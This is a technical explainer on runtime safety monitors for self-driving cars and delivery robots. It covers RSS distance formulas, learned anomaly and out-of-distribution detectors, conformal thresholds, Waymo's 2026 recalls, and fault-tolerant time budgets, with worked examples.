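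Another rule, that the road should be "sufficiently clear ahead", required a model of the whole manoeuvre, from pulling out to cutting back in. Whether the road is clear enough depends partly on how quickly the car is planned to overtake, information that an outside monitor may not have. If the monitor assumes a slow manoeuvre, it will report violations when a quicker one would have been safe.

Some advice cannot be checked from outside because it concerns the driver's reasoning. The Code warns drivers, for instance, not to assume that they can simply follow another vehicle that is overtaking. Harper and colleagues also found that a monitor needs to know when each rule applies. A check for smooth braking, for example, will fail whenever the car has to accelerate.

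### Safety envelopes

A safety envelope is the range of speeds and distances within which a machine can still avoid a collision. The simplest indicator is time to collision, the gap to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car travelling at 15 m/s, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10 m/s, has a time to collision of six seconds. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, the gap never closes and the time is infinite, even if they are only 2 metres apart. Time to collision does not account for the possibility that the front car will brake.

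Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) takes that braking into account. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems. Their minimum following distance is:

d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_f))

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at no less than b_r, while the front car brakes at no more than b_f. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last subtracts the front car's braking distance.

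Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1 = 25.7 metres. If rain cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the minimum distance rises to 36.4 metres.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, if the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_f. They want regulators to help choose values such as b_f. A very high b_f makes the proof cover more situations, but in the extreme case the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which would prevent normal traffic.

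### What the formula leaves out

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) describe a gap they found in the original analysis of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) during a joint project to check and improve it. The RSS formula for safe following distance compares where the two cars stop, so it can miss a collision while both are still braking.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² approaches a lorry travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at only 2 m/s². If the car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and doesn't accelerate in that time, it needs 35 metres to stop and the lorry needs 25, so the formula requires a gap of 10 metres. But the car closes 5.25 metres on the lorry before it brakes and another 10.1 metres before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of at least 15.3 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, it would hit the lorry while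 both were still braking. Koopman and colleagues add a correction for cases in which the rear car is faster and has better brakes.

Real braking also depends on conditions that the car may not detect. Slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes reduce it, while unusually good tyres can let the car in front brake harder. A single worst-case distance that covered both an icy hill and a flat, dry road would be too long to be practical. Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the operational design domain into small sets of conditions, each with strict limits within which engineers can prove that the distance is safe. This leaves uncertainty about whether the car has selected the right set.

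*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) raises the more basic objection that the main purpose of RSS is to rule out responsibility for an accident, rather than to show that no unreasonable risk remains. RSS allows a car to make "reasonable" assumptions about people it can't see, such as a child behind a parked car. If the child runs out faster than assumed, the car could injure the child and still not be to blame under the model. A safety case has to address injury as well as blame, so it needs evidence for those assumptions. The paper notes that the developers of RSS did not disclose how they assessed the remaining risk.

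### Do commands and sensor readings fit each other?

Checking for a safe distance is a poor way to detect that a robot is turning too late in an empty corridor. A monitor can instead learn normal behaviour and check whether the machine's commands and sensor readings fit together. *Adversarial Learning-Based On-Line Anomaly Monitoring for Assured Autonomy* (Patel, Saridena et al., 2018) describes an early monitor that checks this in both directions, from readings to commands and from commands to readings.

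One monitor uses a neural network to check whether a steering command fits the current camera image. The network scores a range of possible commands, and the monitor raises an alarm if the actual command is too far from the best-scoring one. For example, if the image shows a corridor bending right and the controller commands straight ahead, the problem lies in the controller or its input.

A second network uses the last four images and the steering commands to predict what the camera will show next for each of 15 possible steering angles. The monitor finds the prediction closest to the real image and compares its steering angle with the one the controller requested. On the delivery robot, this check could reveal the weak right-hand motor without any data from the motor, because the controller would command a straight path while the images matched a turn to the right.

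The researchers tested the monitor on a small ground vehicle in a corridor. A human driver deliberately turned too late or too early and hit the wall, and both checks flagged the errors. They also used recordings of ordinary road driving. The paper presents example plots but no detection or false-alarm rates, so it shows that the idea can work but not how reliably.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes several later monitors that used other kinds of evidence. SelfOracle, from 2020, tries to rebuild each camera image and treats a large error as a sign of coming trouble. ThirdEye, from 2022, uses maps of which parts of an image influence the driving network. REDriver, from 2024, returns to written rules and uses STL to check the car's planned path.

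### Commands that are safe now but ruin the mission

A command can pass every distance check and still be wrong. For example, the delivery robot's planner might send it down a long riverside path that is safe throughout, but without enough battery to return. The robot would then be stranded after dark.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that checks each command before the car carries it out. The car's mission is to visit a set of checkpoints and reach a goal on limited fuel, without entering forbidden areas. The monitor simulates the next few steps and rejects the command if any step would bring the car too close to a collision or the road edge, or make the mission impossible to complete. After a rejection, a simple fallback controller keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

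The researchers tested six set-ups in a motorway simulator, with 108 runs each. They inserted faults that made the planner skip checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or waste fuel. Without a monitor, the car completed its mission in 44% of runs. With three monitors that checked only driving safety, it completed between 40% and 48%, and those monitors detected none of the mission faults. The new monitor raised mission completion to 73% and cut the rate of forbidden-area violations from 0.31 to 0.15. Its detection rate was 0.59.

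The other three monitors predictably scored zero, since they had no information about the mission. A fourth, which checked the mission's current state without looking ahead, had a detection rate of 0.41, but only 44% of missions succeeded because its alarms often came too late. Success rose to 52% when the monitor looked one step ahead and 72% when it looked four steps ahead. Looking more than six steps ahead brought no further gain.

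In runs without faults, the monitor also rejected 8% of good commands when predicting four steps ahead. Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 unsuccessful runs, of which 24 involved a failure of driving safety. The fallback controller had been active in all 30, while only nine involved a missed or late detection, and they conclude that the fallback was the main weakness. A smaller test with a learned driving controller gave similar results, with success rising from 28% to 75% over 36 runs.

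### Predicting collisions from inside the driving software

EvoEye uses the messages that pass between parts of the driving software to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. The messages contain the objects the car has detected, their predicted paths, the car's own planned path, and its steering, throttle and brake commands. A separate small neural network processes each kind of message, and another combines the results over the last ten frames into a risk score from 0 to 1. The calculation takes about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

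The second part of EvoEye looks for the monitor's mistakes. It runs simulated traffic scenarios, checks where the risk score was wrong, and generates new scenarios, some close to earlier ones and others from anywhere in the range. The closer a scenario is to known mistakes, the more likely the search is to stay nearby. The developers then retrain the monitor on the results. All of this happens before release, and the monitor doesn't change while the car is in use.

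Cheng and colleagues tested EvoEye on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator, with cars cutting in on a motorway and traffic crossing at a junction. They set every monitor to raise false alarms on about 5% of safe frames. In the table, recall is the share of frames in the three seconds before a collision on which the monitor raised an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that were genuine.

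| Monitor | Motorway recall | Motorway precision | Junction recall | Junction precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23.1% | 12.9% | 21.6% | 32.5% |
| RSS | 31.8% | 15.9% | 26.9% | 37.0% |
| SelfOracle | 30.6% | 16.0% | 52.5% | 49.6% |
| EvoEye before retraining | 47.0% | 20.4% | 76.3% | 56.3% |
| EvoEye after retraining | 53.9% | 23.5% | 77.6% | 55.8% |

EvoEye clearly predicts these collisions better than the other monitors, mostly because of the signals it uses rather than its retraining. The comparison is weaker evidence against RSS than it appears, because RSS specifies when a car must start braking, and many violations of its distance never lead to a crash. The comparison also did not test whether a car that obeyed RSS would have avoided the collisions.

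The warnings also came earlier. When the researchers required three alarms in a row, EvoEye, before retraining, gave an average of 2.3 seconds' notice on the motorway and 2.5 at the junction, compared with 1.1 and 1.7 for SelfOracle. The extra time helps, but a car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs three seconds to stop. Cheng and colleagues took their three-second horizon from research on tightening seat belts before a crash, and they note that it doesn't guarantee enough time to intervene.

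False alarms are the main obstacle to using EvoEye to trigger emergency braking. At ten frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 1,800 false alarms an hour. When the rate was lowered to 1%, recall on the motorway fell to 22%, even after retraining. A quarter of the motorway test scenarios and half of the junction scenarios ended in a collision, but collisions are very rare on ordinary roads, so a far smaller share of alarms would be genuine there than in the table.

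### Gaps in the rules and errors in the predictions

Checking a robot against written rules cannot detect unsafe behaviour that the rules allow. The rule for obstacles within 2 m sets no minimum distance, so a robot that slows to 0.19 m/s and then rolls into the child's legs does not break it. The rule also requires only one slow moment in each second, which a robot could satisfy by repeatedly braking and speeding up again. Engineers can close both gaps with a second rule that the robot must never move when an obstacle is within 0.3 m. They can find other gaps by searching simulations for collisions in which the robot broke no rule.

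Learned monitors can fill some of these gaps but, like learned fault detectors, they may err in conditions missing from their training data. Patel and colleagues used road recordings from clear days, so snow might cause false alarms. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that real sensors and traffic may differ from their simulation and that EvoEye still needs tests on real vehicles. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) combines forecasts with formal rules, but even a careful forecast can allow for only limited differences between new conditions and the data it was based on.

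Physical formulas need no training, but they work only if their assumed limits hold, and cautious limits slow the vehicle down. As with motor faults, a system can combine the two approaches, using a simple distance rule to trigger the brakes and the learned score to prompt milder responses, such as slowing down early. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) similarly combines a monitor for stated requirements with one for anomalies.

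### When the monitor relies on faulty perception

The most serious weakness of both rules and predictions is that they can miss a hazard when the perception software misses it. If the delivery robot's camera software fails to detect the child, the recorded distance to the nearest obstacle stays at, say, 5 m, and the monitor calculates a robustness of +3 while the robot drives into the child. EvoEye can make the same mistake because it uses the same detected objects as the driving software, although its planning and control signals may give other clues. Time to collision and RSS also relied on Apollo's perception in that test, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that perception errors may have contributed to the two methods' missed warnings. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) warns against blindly trusting learned perception in safety-critical decisions.

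The main remedy is independent sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect any object. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) applies a similar requirement to the area near the car, where a monitor checks that camera and laser-scanner detections agree.

Using subsystems that fail independently can greatly reduce the testing needed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for one fatality per billion hours of driving, which would take at least a billion hours to demonstrate directly. They argue that with redundant sensing, around 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough, because two subsystems that each fail dangerously once in 32,000 hours, independently of each other, will both fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours.

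But this result depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. If one failure in a hundred affects both, for example because of heavy snow or a shared power supply, they fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, roughly 300 times as often as if their failures were independent. A manufacturer that relies on this argument needs evidence about joint failures, which are much rarer and harder to measure than the failures of each subsystem.

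On the delivery robot, an ultrasonic sensor wired directly to the monitor could measure the distance to the child without using the camera software. If either the camera or the ultrasonic sensor can stop the robot, it will miss fewer obstacles but make more needless stops. Requiring both to agree has the opposite effect.

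## Detecting unfamiliar surroundings and unreliable perception

A context monitor checks whether a machine is in surroundings its designers prepared it for. The simpler checks compare conditions such as rain and light with the limits of the operational design domain. It is harder to check whether the images reaching a learned perception model resemble its training images. Images that don't are out-of-distribution inputs, and the model may misread them without any other sign of trouble.

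The delivery robot may need both checks on one trip, because a rain sensor can detect that a shower has become too heavy but not that the training images never included a film crew's cables.

### Checking the stated limits

Each limit of the domain needs a signal that the machine can measure, and each signal misses something. The table gives illustrative limits for the delivery robot.

| Limit | Signal | What the signal can miss |
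|---|---|---|
| At most 4 mm of rain per hour | Rain sensor | Deep puddles that remain after the rain stops |
| At least 10 lux, about the level of a lit street at night | Light meter | Glare from a low sun |
| Pavements and marked crossings only | Position on the map | A position error that hides a drift into the road |
| A map that is less than a day old and matches the scene | Map date, and the gap between mapped and measured kerbs | A closure that workers set up an hour ago without moving the kerbs |

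If the robot stopped at 4 mm per hour and restarted just below that, rain fluctuating around the limit would make it stop and start repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this by setting a lower limit for restarting, such as 3 mm per hour. If the robot needs ten minutes to reach shelter, it should turn back before the rain reaches the limit.

Waymo used limits of this kind after problems with flooded roads. Its cars might detect a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road and slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated the cars' maps. NHTSA recorded that all affected cars had the update by 20 April 2026. A weather limit doesn't require a car to judge the depth of water, but it also keeps cars off roads that never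 flood.

### Inside the domain but outside the training data

A machine can be within its operational design domain and still receive images that its perception model cannot handle. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a particular sign because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Checking the car's location could rule out Chinese signs, but it could not reveal which European signs the model had failed to learn for either reason.

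The right response to an unfamiliar image depends on what makes it unfamiliar. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model has no label for dogs. The model cannot label the dog correctly, so the car's response shouldn't depend on getting a better answer from it.

Fog, darkness or a damaged camera changes how a scene looks in an image but not which objects are in it. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of images, p(x), changes while the probability of each label for a given image, p(y|x), stays the same. Noise-removal software or a backup sensor may help in these cases, but not when a familiar kind of object takes an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck, or a pedestrian in a winter coat when all the training images were taken in summer.

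### Rebuilding the image

The autoencoders that detect motor faults can also work on images, where a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image triggers the alarm. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (Habib, Cho and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier experiment that trained an autoencoder on daytime driving and used night-time scenes as the anomalies.

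Comparing an image with the network's reconstruction pixel by pixel gives large objects too much weight. A distant person 20 pixels wide and 50 pixels high covers about 0.05% of a 1,920 by 1,080 image. Even if the network reconstructed the person as empty road, the average error would hardly change, whereas a harmless patch of gravel could raise it considerably. A network that reconstructs images very well may also reconstruct an unfamiliar object accurately, leaving no error to detect.

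A method called GANomaly instead compresses the image into a code, rebuilds the image from it, compresses the rebuilt version and measures the distance between the two codes. Habib and colleagues chose it for its good results on simple image sets such as MNIST, where each image shows a single handwritten digit. Street scenes contain many objects in changing light and weather, so the team selected a large collection of real driving scenes for their evaluation.

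*Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025) bases anomaly detection on a world model, a network that learns from unlabelled camera and laser data how normal scenes look and develop.

### Distance in feature space

A perception network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, before it produces a label. Images that the network processes in similar ways have similar features, so a monitor can measure how far a new image lies from the training images. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

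d(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here x is the new image's list of features and μ (mu) is the average list for the training images. Σ (sigma) is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, so the result is a single number. If the model has several labels, the monitor can calculate the distance to each label's average and use the smallest.

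With only two features, the formula becomes:

d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

Here a and b are the number of standard deviations each feature lies from its average, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the features. Suppose one feature of the delivery robot's camera network responds to the texture of paving stones and the other to sharp edges. The two usually rise and fall together in the training images, with a correlation of 0.8.

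On a brightly lit pavement, both features are two standard deviations above average, so d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 4.4 and the distance is 2.1. On a flooded pavement, the water hides the paving but reflects the edges of buildings, so the first feature is two standard deviations below average and the second is two above. This gives d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4) ÷ 0.36 = 40 and a distance of 6.3. With a threshold of 3, the monitor raises an alarm only for the flood. A separate limit on each feature could not distinguish the two scenes, because each feature is equally far from its average in both.

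If the features of familiar images follow a normal distribution, about 1.1% of those images exceed the threshold of 3, but real features often aren't normally distributed. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, since it has 125,250 separate values for a network with 500 features.

A more basic limitation is that the monitor usually relies on features from the model whose mistakes it should catch. If that model never learned to distinguish a person lying on the ground from a dark patch of tarmac, the two produce similar features, so the person appears familiar.

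### Confidence and disagreement

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* warns that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence, so their raw scores are not a reliable way to detect failures. For example, a classifier with labels only for pedestrians, cars and cyclists typically has to divide 100% probability among those three even when the image shows a dog. It may well give "pedestrian" 90%, so an alarm triggered by a low top probability would miss the error.

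Engineers can get a better signal by training several networks and comparing their answers. Suppose three networks estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian at 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. Their average is 0.5, the same as if all three had given 0.5. Equal answers suggest that the image itself is ambiguous, perhaps because the figure is far away, while widely different answers suggest that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image. However, three networks need about three times the computing power of one.

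Bogdoll trained two models for the same task with different learning methods and searched real driving data for scenes where they disagreed. This method requires no labelled test images, and it revealed whole categories of model failure. The failures occurred most often in situations that seemed normal, so a detector of unfamiliar scenes could easily have missed them. However, comparing models cannot reveal mistakes that they all make, and models trained on similar data are likely to share some.

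### What conformal methods guarantee

Reconstruction errors, distances and disagreement scores all need a threshold. Conformal methods provide one with a mathematical guarantee. Engineers set aside n familiar images that played no part in training, called calibration images, and calculate the anomaly score of each. For a new image, the monitor then calculates:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1)

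The detector raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen limit, such as 0.05. With 99 calibration images and a limit of 0.05, it raises an alarm when at most four of those images scored at least as high as the new image.

A familiar image causes a false alarm with a probability of at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any anomaly score and any distribution of scores, provided that the new image and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new image then has at most a 5% chance of ranking among the top five of the hundred.

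Images drawn independently from one unchanging source are exchangeable, but 99 neighbouring video frames from a sunny morning and a new frame from a wet evening are not. The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over all familiar images. If the robot takes 80% of its images by day and the rest at night, false-alarm rates of 1% by day and 21% at night still average 5%.

The method's guarantee does not cover how many unfamiliar scenes the monitor will detect, which depends on the underlying score. Random scores would also satisfy the guarantee, but the monitor would then flag only about 5% of unfamiliar images.

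Conformal prediction applies the same idea to the perception model's answers. The model returns a set of labels rather than one, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that contains the correct label with a probability of at least 95%. A large set is a warning that the prediction is uncertain. But this guarantee also assumes exchangeability, so it no longer applies when the image comes from a different distribution than the calibration data.

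### Two monitors on a Volkswagen

*Connected Dependability Cage*, by researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, describes a design with a function monitor and an anomaly monitor. The function monitor compares the objects detected by several learned perception models to find disagreements. The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and GANomaly to flag objects or behaviour absent from the training data, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie.

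The function monitor compares only objects in a "Safe Zone" around the car. The zone's size depends on the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and dimensions. Comparing every object would cause many needless alarms, partly because a lidar, or laser scanner, generally covers a longer range and a wider field than a camera. The monitor raises a flag if the models' outputs for an object's class, distance or size differ by more than the tolerances set through a hazard analysis. A majority vote can then exclude a model whose output differs from the others, and the car drives on with the rest.

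When the anomaly monitor raises a flag, the car is designed to switch to backup perception that uses no machine learning. The backup groups laser points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This reduced view lets the car continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop. A flag from either monitor also starts a recording that engineers can use for training, and a remote operator can take over when the car cannot resolve a problem.

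The researchers tested each monitor separately on a VW ID.3 in a car park. For the function monitor, they placed a box bearing a poster of a car in the vehicle's path. The model using camera images classified the poster as a truck, while the model using lidar data did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the poster entered the Safe Zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, the monitor could not use a majority vote to determine which was right.

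To test the anomaly monitor, a person lay down in the vehicle's path. The training data included pedestrians, but none lying down. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, and the car again made an emergency stop.

These tests show that the monitors can work on a real vehicle, but the evaluation was qualitative. It included no detection or false-alarm rates and did not test the switch to backup perception. The person lying down would be a good test of that switch, because a cylinder fits a standing person better. The poster test is weaker evidence of added safety, since an ordinary obstacle detector should stop a car for a box on the road whatever is printed on it.

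### When the lying person became familiar

The researchers then retrained the perception model with the recorded scene and repeated the test. The model now recognised the person as a pedestrian. The anomaly monitor raised no flag, and there was no emergency stop.

The person was in the same danger as before, but the scene was no longer an anomaly because the training data now included it. Bogdoll likewise notes that anomalies stop being anomalies once engineers add them to the training data. Whether such a monitor raises an alarm therefore depends on the training data as much as on the road.

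The anomaly monitor stopped the car in the first run, but after retraining, the person's safety depends on the perception model recognising someone lying down and the planning software stopping the car. The paper does not report how the car's ordinary driving software responded in the second run, so the missing alarm alone does not show that the car had become safer.

One repeated scene is also weak evidence that the model can now recognise people lying on roads in general. It may recognise this person in this car park but miss someone in dark clothes on wet tarmac. If the anomaly monitor now treats all such scenes as familiar, it won't flag the scene when the model misses the person. Before releasing a monitor that no longer flags people lying down, engineers need to test the perception model on many such people who were not in its training data, in different clothes, positions and light.

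### A learned check on tracked objects

Some monitors check the perception software's output instead of the images it receives. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for the list of objects a car is tracking, with each object's position, speed and direction over time. JEPA, or "joint embedding predictive architecture", is a way of training a network without labels.

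During training, the software hides four moments of an object's track. One network turns the incomplete track into codes, and a small predictor uses them to predict the codes of the hidden moments. A second network produces the correct codes from the full track. Its settings are a slowly changing average of the first network's. After training, the first network summarises each track in 32 numbers, and a standard outlier detector compares these with the summaries of normal tracks.

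The study used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 traffic scenes, each 20 seconds long and sampled twice a second. Lidar tracking software extracted 18,253 objects for training and 3,841 for testing. The researchers knew of no public driving dataset with labelled anomalies of this kind, so they created anomalies by adding about 5 m/s to an object's speed at one moment. The test set contained each object with and without such an error.

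| Measure | Best detector on the original tracks | Angle-based detector on the JEPA codes |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.698 | 0.877 |
| Errors detected with 1% false alarms | 14.8% | 23.4% |
| Errors detected with 5% false alarms | 28.5% | 52.9% |
| False alarms when detecting 95% of errors | 59.7% | 52.8% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen object with an error gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The learned codes clearly help, but at a false alarm rate of 1% the monitor still misses about three quarters of the errors. That would make it a poor basis for emergency braking, but it may be acceptable for the use Fertig and colleagues have in mind, which is to collect unusual cases for the manufacturer to analyse as part of the in-service monitoring that ISO 21448 requires.

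The artificial errors may also be easier to detect than real ones. A jump of 5 m/s between samples half a second apart implies an acceleration of 10 m/s², more than most cars can achieve, and the object's recorded positions would show no matching movement. A simple physical check might catch many such errors, but the study did not compare its monitor with one. No check on tracked objects can detect a pedestrian whom the tracking software missed entirely.

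Researchers need better test data to determine how well these methods work. Staging anomalies on real roads is often dangerous or impossible, so Bogdoll creates them in a simulator. This work includes AnoVox, a benchmark for detectors that combine data from several kinds of sensor. A simulator can supply many labelled anomalies, though detectors may perform differently on real sensor data.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

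A safety monitor that perfectly detected unfamiliar scenes could still miss dangers in familiar ones and raise alarms about harmless anomalies. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* makes this point about perception models and adds that the boundary between familiar and out-of-distribution inputs is ambiguous.

Models make mistakes even when the test images are of the same kind as the training images. According to the same 2024 survey, the best model on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was right about 91% of the time. On Cityscapes, a benchmark of street scenes, the best model scored 84.5%. This score measures how closely the areas that the model marks as road, car or person overlap with the true ones.

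Suppose the delivery robot's camera takes 1,000 pictures, of which 900 are familiar and 100 are not. Its model misreads 3% of the familiar pictures and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, making 27 and 30 errors respectively. A perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would flag all 100, including the 70 that the model read correctly. It would catch 30 of the 57 errors but miss the 27 on familiar pictures. These figures are invented, but when most of a machine's surroundings are familiar, even a low error rate in them can produce a large share of all errors.

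### Waymo's recalls of November 2026

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026, which apparently covered its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic.

Waymo had already recalled cars over freeway construction zones in June. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six incidents in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo then updated its software to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other freeway hazards and slow down when it detects that the car might be in one.

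The problem returned with eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 6 November, Waymo updated the software again to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these 11 incidents. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless freeway service, calling it an "imminent hazard", and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country.

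A detector of unfamiliar images might not have helped, because cones, signs and empty lanes are all common. The monitor would have had to recognise that a line of cones across a lane closes everything beyond it, even if the road there looks clear. For planned roadworks, it could instead have compared the car's route with the road authority's list of closures, which is a check of map validity. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones better, but these would not cover a closure missing from the list.

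According to NHTSA, the software behind the recall that Waymo decided on in June may have failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. If a car detected the cones and drove between them to avoid something else, there would have been no perception error for a monitor to detect. In that case, a separate rule against entering a closed lane would have been more useful.

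In another incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the hard shoulder. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that police cars create a rolling roadblock by switching on their lights and weaving slowly across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. Any single image would have shown a police car on a freeway, which is a familiar sight. The monitor would have had to follow the police car's movement for several seconds and recognise it as an order to stay behind.

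The recall over hand-directed junctions followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The monitor would have needed to remember the officer's last signal. If a bus passes in front of the officer, the camera image shows an ordinary junction, but that signal still applies. As with a lost radio link, the car has to treat the missing signal as missing information, not as permission to go.

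Waymo completed its software update for junctions where people direct traffic by hand on 6 November, but was still working on a permanent fix for closed lanes when it filed the recalls. Keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime narrows the operational design domain and rules out many useful routes, but a car can use its map to tell whether a road is a freeway far more reliably than it can interpret a line of cones.

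### Targeting the errors that matter

One reply to the objection about unfamiliar scenes is to judge monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions, whether or not the input is unfamiliar, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* recommends. Unfamiliarity is then one of several signs of a possible error, along with disagreement between models or an object that vanishes from one frame to the next. The survey still recommends that engineers test a monitor separately on every kind of unfamiliar input that their safety analysis identifies, because a monitor that works in fog may fail on overturned trucks.

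Many wrong predictions are harmless. If a delivery robot's software labels a statue across the road as a pedestrian, nothing changes, but if the software misses a bollard two metres ahead, the robot may hit it. *Connected Dependability Cage* uses a Safe Zone to ignore disagreements about objects that pose no immediate danger.

A monitor could also run the planning software twice, once with each model's version of the scene. If one model labels an object a pedestrian and the other a cyclist, but the robot would stop for both, the disagreement can be analyzed later. If the robot would stop under one version and drive on under the other, it should take the cautious option. Some researchers use a language model to judge whether an odd scene should change the plan.

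This approach needs a good definition of what matters to the task, and a zone based on braking distance can be too small. At 29 m/s, or about 65 miles per hour, a car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 120 metres to stop, but a sign announcing a closed ramp may matter from much farther away. Comparing detected objects can also miss the danger. If the camera and lidar models both correctly detect no objects in a closed lane, their outputs match, and the monitor raises no alarm as the car drives in.

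## From alarm to safe state

A machine can still hurt someone even if its monitor raises a correct alarm. The alarm may come too late for the brakes to help, or the response may need the part that has failed. The response can also create the danger, as it may have done when Baidu's taxis stopped in live traffic in Wuhan.

### The time budget

Detection, decision and reaction must all fit within the fault-tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the ISO 26262 definition of this interval as the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event.

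Suppose the cracked joint slows the delivery robot's right wheel by 12%, from 1.5 to 1.32 m/s, while a pedestrian walks 0.3 m to the robot's right. The robot turns at 0.18 ÷ 0.5 = 0.36 radians per second. At a constant speed v and turn rate ω, it drifts sideways by about

y = ½·v·ω·t²

At v = 1.5 m/s, the drift reaches 0.3 m after about 1.05 seconds. The robot's centre actually moves at 1.41 m/s, which would give 1.09 seconds, so 1.05 seconds is a slightly cautious estimate.

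| Step | Motor-equation detector | Slower detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.05 s | 0.50 s |
| Decision | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Braking to a standstill | 0.60 s | 0.60 s |
| Total | 0.75 s | 1.20 s |
| Margin before 1.05 s | 0.30 s | None, 0.15 s too late |

The robot needs an emergency deceleration of 2.5 m/s² to stop in 0.6 seconds. At the 1.5 m/s² assumed elsewhere, braking takes one second, so the robot would not stop by the deadline even with the fast detector.

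The budget assumes the robot keeps its speed until the deadline, but it slows down while braking. If both wheels braked evenly, the robot with the slower detector would stop after drifting only about 0.2 m. But a robot with a faulty motor may not brake evenly, and if the right wheel slows faster than the left, the turn becomes sharper. Engineers should measure the extra margin gained from slowing down before they rely on it.

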